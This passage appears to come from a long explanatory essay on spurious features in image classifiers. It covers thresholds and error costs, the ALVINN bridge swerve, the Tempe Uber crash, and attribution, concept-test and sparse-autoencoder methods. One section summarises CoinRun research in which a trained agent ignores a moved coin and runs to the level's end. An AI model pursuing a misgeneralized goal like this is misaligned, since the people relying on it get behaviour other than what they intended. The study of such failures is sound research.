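where $F_t$ is the classifier's score for class $t$ and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. A second model, which handles both images and text, judges whether the changed feature is relevant to the task. Detect reports an irrelevant feature as spurious if changing it moves the score past the threshold. In tests on a classifier that looks for glasses, changes to eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes changed its answer.

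Detect can create conflict cases that no one has photographed, so it can expose errors that slice discovery would miss. But the generator's settings do not separate features perfectly, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 means complete separation. When a setting clearly changes a relevant feature and slightly changes something else, Detect ignores the side effect. A setting that thickened a tree's branches and also made its leaves a little greener would count as relevant, even if the classifier had responded only to the green. The generator also learns from photographs, so if the tree team trained it on photographs from summer walks, it might be able to turn the leaves brown but would probably never produce a bare oak.

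## How a misplaced class boundary becomes an action

An error that survives testing does no harm until something acts on the classifier's output. Suppose the tree team sells its detector to a company that flies delivery drones. The drone's camera takes a picture, the network computes a score, and a formula converts the score into a probability. A rule then converts the probability into a label. With two classes the rule is usually a threshold, such as "tree" above 0.5, and with more classes it picks the class with the highest score. Another program, the planner, uses the label to choose a path, and the motors move the drone along it.

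If the planner receives only the label, it gets the same "no tree" whether the probability of a tree was 0.49 or 0.0003. In other systems, a person reads the label and decides what to do instead of a planner.

### The same mistakes at different prices

Suppose detector A labels 10,000 photographs, missing 50 trees and giving 50 false alarms, so it is 99% accurate. Detector B misses only 10 trees but gives 290 false alarms, so it is 97% accurate. The table shows what their mistakes would cost, at invented prices, in three uses.

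| Use of the label | Cost of a missed tree | Cost of a false alarm | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a photo album | $0.01 | $0.01 | $1 | $3 |
| Sending inspectors to count trees | $5 | $20 | $1,250 | $5,850 |
| Steering a drone | $2,000 | $1 | $100,050 | $20,290 |

The same mistakes by detector A cost about 100,000 times as much in the drone as in the album. The drone company should also prefer detector B, which is less accurate but costs a fifth as much.

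A company that knows these costs can move the threshold. If $p$ is the probability of a tree, flying straight on costs $2000p$ on average and a detour costs $1-p$. The detour is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{1}{2001} \approx 0.0005,$$

so the drone should steer around anything with more than about a one in 2,000 chance of being a tree. This is a sensible rule if the probabilities are right.

### Confident errors on familiar inputs

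A spurious feature can make the probabilities badly wrong. In the earlier detector with two weights, training kept the weights on branching and greenness in the ratio 1 to 3 while both grew. Suppose the team stops training when they reach 1 and 3. The usual formula for turning a score $z$ into a probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives these results for three trees:

| Tree | Branching | Greenness | Score | Probability of "tree" |
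|---|---|---|---|---|
| In leaf | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| Greenness absent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Greenness conflicts | 1 | −3 | −8 | 0.0003 |

The last tree scores below even the drone company's cautious threshold, so the drone flies into it. Some systems abstain, passing a case to a person when the probability is neither high nor low. Abstaining between 0.01 and 0.99 would catch the tree with no greenness signal, but not the one whose greenness signal is misleading. Longer training on the same pictures would not help either. Doubling both weights would change the last score from −8 to −16, so the detector would give the same wrong answer with even more confidence.

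Another safeguard is to check for unfamiliar inputs. In this example, each value is familiar and only the combination is new. Every tree in the training data has a branching value of 1, and every picture without a tree has a greenness value of −3. A check could therefore flag this input only if it examined the features together.

Even a check on combinations can fail if it relies on the network's own internal activity. Gradient starvation may have kept the network from learning about branching. A bare oak would then produce the same internal activity as an empty field, so the check could not tell them apart. A separate model that had learned about branches for some other purpose would be better at distinguishing them. But it would also raise alarms about harmless novelties, such as an unusual sky, and each alarm would cause a detour or take up a person's time.

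### The swerve at the bridge

Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, describes a confident error of this kind on a real road. At Carnegie Mellon University, he built ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images after a few minutes of a person's driving. One version had only four units between the camera image and a row of outputs for steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. The vehicle steered in the direction where activity in that row was highest.

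For highway driving, he trained a network on two miles of a four-lane divided road, where grass always filled the upper left corner of the picture. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the patch of grass looked, so its size was a good guide to how sharply to turn right. The network then drove the vehicle for about four miles, until it reached a bridge where barriers replaced the grass. The vehicle swerved dramatically, and the safety driver had to take over.

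Pomerleau traced the cause by drawing the network's weights as a picture. The weights from the upper corners of the image were large, while those from the centre and bottom were mostly small. He also tested the network on 180 images, and its steering error more than doubled on the 32 with a guardrail on the left. Twenty-five years later, he gave a slightly different account in Scientific American, recalling that he had been guiding a Humvee through city streets and had found the cause only after testing the network's responses to many visual stimuli. The thesis also describes a method for probing the responses of individual units, so he may have used both approaches.

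As far as either account shows, he didn't know that the network was steering by the grass until it swerved. The case therefore fits the argument's conclusion better than any other here. It also supports his claim that neural networks "are not just black boxes", since he found the basis of the error by looking inside the network, although it had only four hidden units and all its weights fit on one page.

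Before the incident at the bridge, the same network had often swerved towards or away from other vehicles, depending on how bright they were against the background. The swerves were small, so the safety driver let the run continue. An observer could have concluded from them that something was wrong, but not that the grass was the cause.

Pomerleau called the guardrail a relatively minor change to the image. The lane markings were still there, and a person would hardly have noticed the difference. He doubted that a longer training drive would have solved the problem. Grass is a good guide over many miles, so relying on it can lower a network's total error even if it causes large errors on a few bridges.

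### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's labels and predictions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

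| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

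The label mattered because the planner assigned a goal to each kind of object. It predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system also discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road.

The car had enough time to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase that deceleration at up to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The car could therefore have stopped in time if it had started braking within three and a half seconds of detection. At the end of that period, the system classified what it had detected as a bicycle and predicted that it would travel along the next lane.

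The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had designed it to delay braking for one second in such situations while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. By the end of the delay, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the engineers had not designed the system to brake hard merely to reduce the impact. The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

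It is less clear whether a spurious feature caused the wrong labels. In one passage, the NTSB writes that because the woman was crossing away from a crosswalk, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. If the classifier needed a crosswalk to recognise a pedestrian, its mistake would resemble the failure to recognise a cow without grass. But later, in its analysis, the NTSB says that the missing crosswalk affected path prediction, and attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Neither passage establishes which features led to "vehicle" or "bicycle".

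The investigators could fully explain the planner's role in the crash because people had written its rules. The situation was also foreseeable, since Uber already trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence about errors whose basis nobody knows, but much better evidence that the effect of a wrong label depends on the program that receives it.

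### An error that shows only in where the agent goes

In the video game CoinRun, a player runs through a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes training an agent, a program that chooses actions and learns from rewards, to play the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

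The agent could still jump and avoid enemies. The researchers counted dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and reaching the end without the coin as a failure to pursue the intended goal. They compared the second kind of failure to a classifier's reliance on unreliable features.

A success rate can hide this error, because an agent running to the end may hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first figure might be taken as evidence that the trained agent was partly looking for coins. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

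The researchers had two hypotheses about what the agent was pursuing, and they could test them by moving the coin, without looking inside the network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent collect them anywhere. The experiment shows that an ordinary-looking success can rest on the wrong association, and that people can easily discover the error when they know what to vary.

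### Safeguards beyond the classifier's own confidence

A system can limit its actions without judging whether its output is right. For highway driving, Pomerleau restricted ALVINN's sharpest turn to a radius of 100 metres, compared with 20 metres on other roads, partly to prevent sudden swerves into another lane. For short times, a vehicle moving at speed $v$ on a curve of radius $R$ moves sideways by about

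$$\frac{(vt)^2}{2R}$$

after $t$ seconds. At 50 mph and a radius of 100 metres, that is 2.5 metres in the first second. The limit gives a driver some time to react, but not much.

Pomerleau also developed ways to estimate a network's reliability and used them to choose between networks trained for different kinds of road, which can help when a one-lane road becomes a two-lane road. He treated guardrails and passing cars as a separate problem, because they appear briefly and leave most of the picture unchanged.

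A second system can catch errors that the first one misses, if the two don't make the same mistake. The Volvo in Tempe came with its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, because of possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these figures may be optimistic. However, the NTSB also cites a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in which a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

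Human supervision, which had worked at the bridge, failed in Tempe. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, and records show that her phone was streaming a video. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

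It also blamed the company for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had recently gone from two people in each car to one. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the company's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. If a network often swerves at passing cars, its driver has frequent reasons to watch the road. As the system improves, those reasons become rarer, so the driver is more likely to be inattentive when it does make an error.

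Reviewing outputs before the system acts on them is easier than intervening in a moving car, because the reviewer has more time. But a company that sends reviewers only the uncertain cases will never send them the bare oak to which the classifier gave a tree probability of 0.0003. To catch confident errors, it must also send a random sample, which finds rare errors as slowly after release as before.

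Staged release begins in conditions where errors do less harm. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop, a top speed of 25 mph and two people in each car. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about 31% of the distance at 25 mph that it needs at 45 mph. The lower speed reduces the harm from any error, whatever its basis, but the early stage may not reveal the error. For example, a drone company that starts with slow flights in July could complete the stage without its drones encountering a bare tree.

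### Are most of these errors cheap?

A critic could accept all this and reply that people usually notice such errors when little is at stake. CoinRun's agent did no damage, and Pomerleau regained control of the vehicle. Uber's record before Tempe also partly supports this view. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two, once when it hit a bent bollard and once when the operator steered into a parked car to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

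These figures count only collisions, so they leave out errors that operators corrected in time. Still, they suggest that supervised testing usually limits harm. The critic is probably right about most errors, which is consistent with the argument's conclusion. Nobody noticed the error at the bridge until the car swerved, but it did almost no harm because someone was ready to take the wheel.

The reply is less convincing when an error causes little trouble because nobody notices it. Someone who searches a photo album for trees will see a green net among the results, but won't see the winter oak that the search left out. Thousands of users could search their albums for years without complaining about missing oaks. If the drone company then buys the detector because of its good record, that record will contain almost no information about missed trees, the mistake that matters most for a drone.

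## What explanations of single predictions reveal

Besides checking the detector's record with photo albums, the drone company can ask why the detector labelled a particular photograph "tree". A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's answer that a separate method produces afterwards. An attribution map scores each part of the picture by its importance to the answer. A concept test measures how strongly the answer depends on an idea that a person supplies, such as "green". An influence ranking lists the training pictures that contributed most to the answer. If any of these methods reliably revealed what a classifier bases its answers on, it would refute the second premise.

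### How to draw an attribution map

The simplest map uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for a class and $x_i$ is one of the numbers in the picture, the importance of that number is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Backpropagation computes this for every pixel at once, much as it computes the effect of every weight during training.

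The gradient describes only tiny changes, and it can be close to zero where the output has levelled off. The method of integrated gradients therefore follows a straight path from a baseline picture $\bar{x}$, usually all black, to the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

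The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score.

The two-weight detector has weights of 1 for branching and 3 for greenness, and it gives an ordinary tree a score of 10. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign 1 to branching and 9 to greenness, which is correct. A tree with no greenness signal, (1, 0), scores only 1. With the same baseline, the method assigns 1 to branching and 0 to greenness, even though the missing greenness is why the score fell. With an ordinary tree as the baseline, it assigns 0 to branching and −9 to greenness. This identifies the problem, but the team would have to think of comparing the picture with a leafy tree. Bender and colleagues make the general point that attribution methods cannot highlight the absence of a feature.

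A more direct method removes part of the picture and measures how the answer changes. Researchers have often covered the part with a grey or blurred patch, but a grey square is an unusual thing to find in a photograph, and the square itself may change the answer. Vision transformers avoid this problem because they accept a list of patches of any length. The method in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* therefore deletes each patch $k$ outright, and the patch's influence is the resulting fall in confidence from $\hat{y}$ to $\hat{y}_{-k}$:

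$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}.$$

Deleting one patch at a time can understate a feature that covers many patches. Suppose a tree's greenness adds 9 points to its score, spread evenly over 100 patches, and its branching adds 1 point, all from a single patch. Deleting a green patch lowers the score from 10 to 9.91, while deleting the branching patch lowers it to 9. When the scores are converted to probabilities, deleting the branching patch has about 18 times the effect of deleting a green one. A map of these effects would make branching look like the main feature, although greenness contributes nine-tenths of the score.

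### Where the evidence lies and what it is

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction, but not which properties of those parts the classifier used. For example, two detectors might use the same two neighbouring pixels, with green values $a$ and $b$. One measures greenness by computing $a + b$, and the other detects an edge, such as the outline of a twig, by computing $a - b$. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Many maps show only the size of the gradient at each pixel, so the two maps would be identical even though one detector responds to colour and the other to shape. Keeping the signs would distinguish these two detectors, but in a real photograph the signs often vary from pixel to pixel like noise, and a person mostly sees which areas of the map are bright.

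Suppose the team makes a gradient map for an oak in full leaf, and the bright area covers the crown. The crown contains both the branches and the green color, so a detector that relied on either could produce much the same map. The team might even find the map reassuring, because the bright area is on the tree, not the background.

Some properties of a picture have no particular location. Bender and colleagues note that attribution methods can miss a classifier's sensitivity to an object's size or position, or to the picture's colour profile. If one camera gave every tree picture a slight yellow tint, no region of the attribution map would correspond to the tint.

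### Concept tests and influential training pictures

A concept test called TCAV measures reliance on a named property. A person collects pictures that share a concept, such as green things, and other pictures that don't. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups by their activity in one layer of the network, and its weights form a vector $v$ that points towards "green" in that layer. If $h$ is the layer's activity for a photograph, the sensitivity of the tree score to green is

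$$\nabla_h S(h) \cdot v.$$

A positive value means that shifting the activity towards green raises the tree score. This could distinguish green from branching, provided that somebody thought of testing green. (Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, look for meaningful directions without a person naming them first.)

Influence functions estimate how the loss $\ell$ on a test picture $x_t$ would change if a training picture $x_i$ counted slightly more in training:

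$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_w \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell(x_i),$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Roughly speaking, a training picture helps if it pushes the weights in the direction that the test picture needs. A person looks at the top-ranked pictures and tries to see what they share with the test picture.

In the two-weight detector, every training example has the same effect on the weights, so the ranking contains no information. A real network would rank some pictures above others, but for a leafy test tree the highest-ranked pictures would probably be other leafy trees, which have both greenness and branches.

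### Snow, a photographer's tag and ping-pong balls

In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues used a method called LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to a network's outputs on altered copies of one picture. The researchers had built the flaw into the classifier on purpose, so the case shows only that an explanation can display a flaw the classifier's makers already know about. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag. Nobody had planted that flaw, so the case is much better evidence that explanations can reveal something new.

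The horse case counts against the second premise in its general form. But snow and tags are easy to find with a map, because they lie outside the animal and a person recognises them immediately. They also appear in ordinary pictures of the class, so an inspector who goes through enough explanations will come across them without having thought of them beforehand. Green leaves meet only two of these conditions, because they are easy to recognise and common but are part of the tree.

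The token-removal study used location to search at a larger scale. For each picture, it divided the influence of the most influential patch outside the box drawn around the object by that of the most influential patch inside. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch is outside the box. For ImageNet pictures that three vision transformers all classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the network trained with labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 for the two that had first learned from images without labels. For pictures that at least one network got wrong, the averages were higher, between 0.83 and 0.94.

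Some classes had much higher ratios. Correctly classified pictures of ping-pong balls averaged between 3.18 and 4.83, depending on the network. The ball often fills only one patch, and in sports pictures the networks tended to rely on the people, which suggests that they recognise ping-pong balls partly by the players. Other high ratios came from faulty boxes, such as one that enclosed a few rapeseed plants and left out the rest of the field. Someone therefore still has to look at the pictures to find out why a ratio is high.

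The researchers also trained networks to classify breast masses in mammograms. In some images, the patches that influenced the classification included fatty tissue from the chest, outside the breast. This is a good reason to suspect an error, but confirming one would require images that differ in this tissue but not in diagnosis.

### Planted signals

The wolf and horse cases are successes researchers chose to report, so they can't show how often explanations fail. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues measured this by planting a signal in images and training networks to rely on it. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays, which the network sorted into five age groups. The signal was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always indicated one particular class.

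They measured a network $f$'s reliance on the signal for class $j$ as the probability

$$\Pr\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

A network counted as "spurious" if this probability was above 0.85, and as "normal" only if the probability stayed below 0.1 for every class and every signal.

They then compared attribution maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

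- **Known signal:** the flawed network's map for a picture with the signal, compared with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High values are good.
- **Unknown signal:** the flawed and normal networks' maps for the same picture without the signal. High values are bad, because the map gives no warning.
- **False alarm:** the normal and flawed networks' maps for the same picture with the signal. High values are bad, because the normal network looks flawed too.

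The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient.

| Comparison | Signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal | blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
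| Unknown signal | tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown signal | blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps marked a known tag fairly well but did much worse with blur. (The blur figures may be unreliable, because another table in the paper gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison.) The maps also tended to mark the tag even when the network ignored it. Across the three datasets, maps from normal networks had similarities between 0.41 and 0.81 with the ideal map for a network that relied on the tag. A bright tag on a map is therefore a reason to run an experiment, such as erasing the tag, but does not by itself show that the network uses it.

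The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak by the study's rule, so the flawed and normal networks' gradient maps differed. But an engineer with only one network has no second map for comparison. Two sound networks trained from different starting weights might also produce maps that differ this much, and comparing them would help to interpret the 0.37.

This part of the study also assumes that the engineer sees only pictures without the signal. That is realistic for a hospital that buys a finished network and has no tags of its own, but not for a team that has the training data, where the tag appears in one class and might show up in the first few maps, as it could in the horse case.

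TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. It raised no false alarms about normal networks. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the scores did not distinguish flawed networks from normal ones. They also tried ACE, a program that proposes concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. ACE separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

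Influence rankings did better with blur. For a test picture containing any of the three signals, flawed networks had more training pictures with that signal near the top of the ranking. But the person had to choose a test picture with the signal and notice what the top-ranked pictures had in common. A common check of such rankings is the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the test picture's class. This share was higher when the network was flawed, so an engineer who relied on it could trust the flawed network more than the sound one.

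### Two hundred participants

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked them to assess dog breed classifiers. Some participants learned in advance which spurious signals might be present. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

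| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the flawed models, whichever method they used. Among those who had been warned, only those who used TCAV rejected them conclusively. This is plausible because TCAV gives a separate score for the suspected signal, while users of the other methods have to spot it in pictures.

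Some explanations still helped the unwarned participants a little. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating fell from 4 for sound models to 3 for flawed ones, while the control group's stayed at 4. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants doubted the flawed models but were not ready to reject them. Influence rankings seem to have made people equally doubtful about sound and flawed models.

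The study is limited because it covered one task with planted signals, and 52 of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning. A professional who could edit pictures and run further tests might start with a vague doubt and find the signal. Still, the study's main result agrees with earlier work that the paper cites. Zhou and colleagues found in 2021 that attribution maps were ineffective for signals that people can't see, even when the researchers knew what the signals were. In a large user study from the same year, Nguyen and colleagues found that the maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training pictures did.

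### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

An explanation can look convincing while containing little information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input layer by layer. This erases what the network has learned, so an explanation that depends on the learned weights should change.

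Gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised a network's layers, but maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers they randomised. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after they randomised several blocks of layers. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as an edge detector does without using a network.

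The formula for integrated gradients helps explain why the outline survives. It multiplies each value by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets exactly zero, whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background will therefore show up as a digit in the map of any network. The signs of the values did change almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but a person who looked only at sizes would miss this.

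In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question what these tests show. They point out that the digit is the only object in its picture, so a map that highlights it may be correct for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. With Guided Backpropagation, the trained network's map marked the relevant object, while the random network's map marked both. They still agree that a map that doesn't depend on the network is useless for finding the network's faults.

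Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also object to the scoring. Maps score better the more they change, so a map of random noise would score well. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so it should stay dark in the map. Guided Backpropagation did better than gradient maps and integrated gradients in tests that blurred parts of a picture and measured how the output changed.

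Given these replies, it is unreasonable to dismiss a method because of the randomisation test alone. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified. But the tree team already knows that its detector has learned something. It needs a map that would look different if the detector had learned greenness instead of branching, and a comparison with random weights gives little evidence of whether a map would. The study with planted signals is closer to the team's problem. In that study, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for flawed and sound networks whenever the tag was absent.

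### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what attribution methods can reveal if they are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the value for a feature depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on how much each feature adds to different combinations of the others.

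A model $f$ with one feature, greenness, shows the problem. Let $x$ be greenness, with a baseline of 0, and suppose the photograph has $x = 1$. Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f$ falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ rises to 0.5, then climbs with a slope of 2 to reach 0 at $x = 1$, the attribution is 0, although a small change in greenness would change the output. If $f$ instead rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises to 0.5 and is flat after that, the attribution is 1, although a small change in greenness would have no effect.

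The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone wants to decide from the attribution alone whether a model responds to a feature near a given picture. Let specificity be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer when it doesn't respond, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance when it does. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the picture and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, which is why integrated gradients gave the right answer for the two-weight detector. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes.

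The guarantee also has to hold for every model in the class, including ones that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the gradient did better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers changed it by up to 10% of its range. People reading a map look for bright regions rather than single pixels, so these results are weaker evidence about whether a map can reveal a hospital tag.

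Correlated features are also hard to rank by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, when two correlated features had equal effects, SHAP's ranking of them flipped nearly half the time. Branching and greenness are correlated in the team's photographs, so their ranking may also be unstable, though it should be steadier if one has a much larger effect than the other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. A group score could show that branching and greenness matter jointly, but the team would still need to separate their effects to predict how the classifier will behave in winter.

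Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. Suppose that the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and that a change of at least $\varepsilon$ occurs somewhere within a distance $\delta$. The chance of detecting it with $n$ random queries is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. For ten pixels that vary together, such as part of a watermark, the paper estimates that a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could search all 120,000 values in a photograph this way. The team would first have to choose a few pixels, or a property such as greenness, to vary.

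## What reading a network's internal features reveals

The tree team can vary greenness in its photographs only if somebody thinks of it. Researchers who read a network's internal activity hope to get such ideas from the network itself. They split the activity into features, look at the pictures that activate each feature, and name it. If a feature that raises the tree score responded to green against sky, the team would have a possible explanation that nobody had to guess.

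### How a sparse autoencoder splits activity into features

Because a network's own units often have several meanings, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activity of one layer. The autoencoder turns that activity, $x$, into a longer list $z$, and then rebuilds $x$ from $z$ as closely as it can:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

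ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activity of one dictionary unit, and each dictionary unit has a direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) that it adds to the rebuilt activity. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic objective, which training minimises:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

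The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second is the total activity of the dictionary units, weighted by $\lambda$. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ most active units for each input.

The earlier example of a layer with four units shows why this can work. Branches activate units 1 and 2, so $x = (1, 1, 0, 0)$. A dictionary that copied the four units would need two entries of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with a direction of length 1 pointing along $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ needs one entry of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both rebuild the activity perfectly, so training favours the dictionary in which one unit stands for branches.

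But the same arithmetic can hide greenness. Suppose greenness and branching have perpendicular directions in a layer, and a leafy tree activates both with strength 1. Separate dictionary units for the two would add $2\lambda$ to the penalty, while a single unit for "leafy tree" would add $1.41\lambda$. The dictionary may also contain a green unit that is active for lawns and frogs but inactive for leafy trees, because the combined unit already covers them. Researchers call this absorption, and *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the known faults of sparse autoencoders. If the team switched off the green unit, the score of a leafy tree wouldn't change, and the team might wrongly conclude that its detector ignores green.

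People name a dictionary unit by looking at the pictures, and the patches within them, that activate it most. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes about 6,600 units that people named this way, from all layers of three vision transformers. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found dictionary units easier to interpret than the networks' own units. Units in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some of them responded to such things as the gap between two objects.

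A unit's name describes what activates it, but the classifier may not use that unit to reach its answer. Researchers test whether it does by ablation. They set the unit to zero or to its usual activity, rebuild the layer's activity with that value, and run the remaining layers to see how the answer changes.

### Following influence from layer to layer

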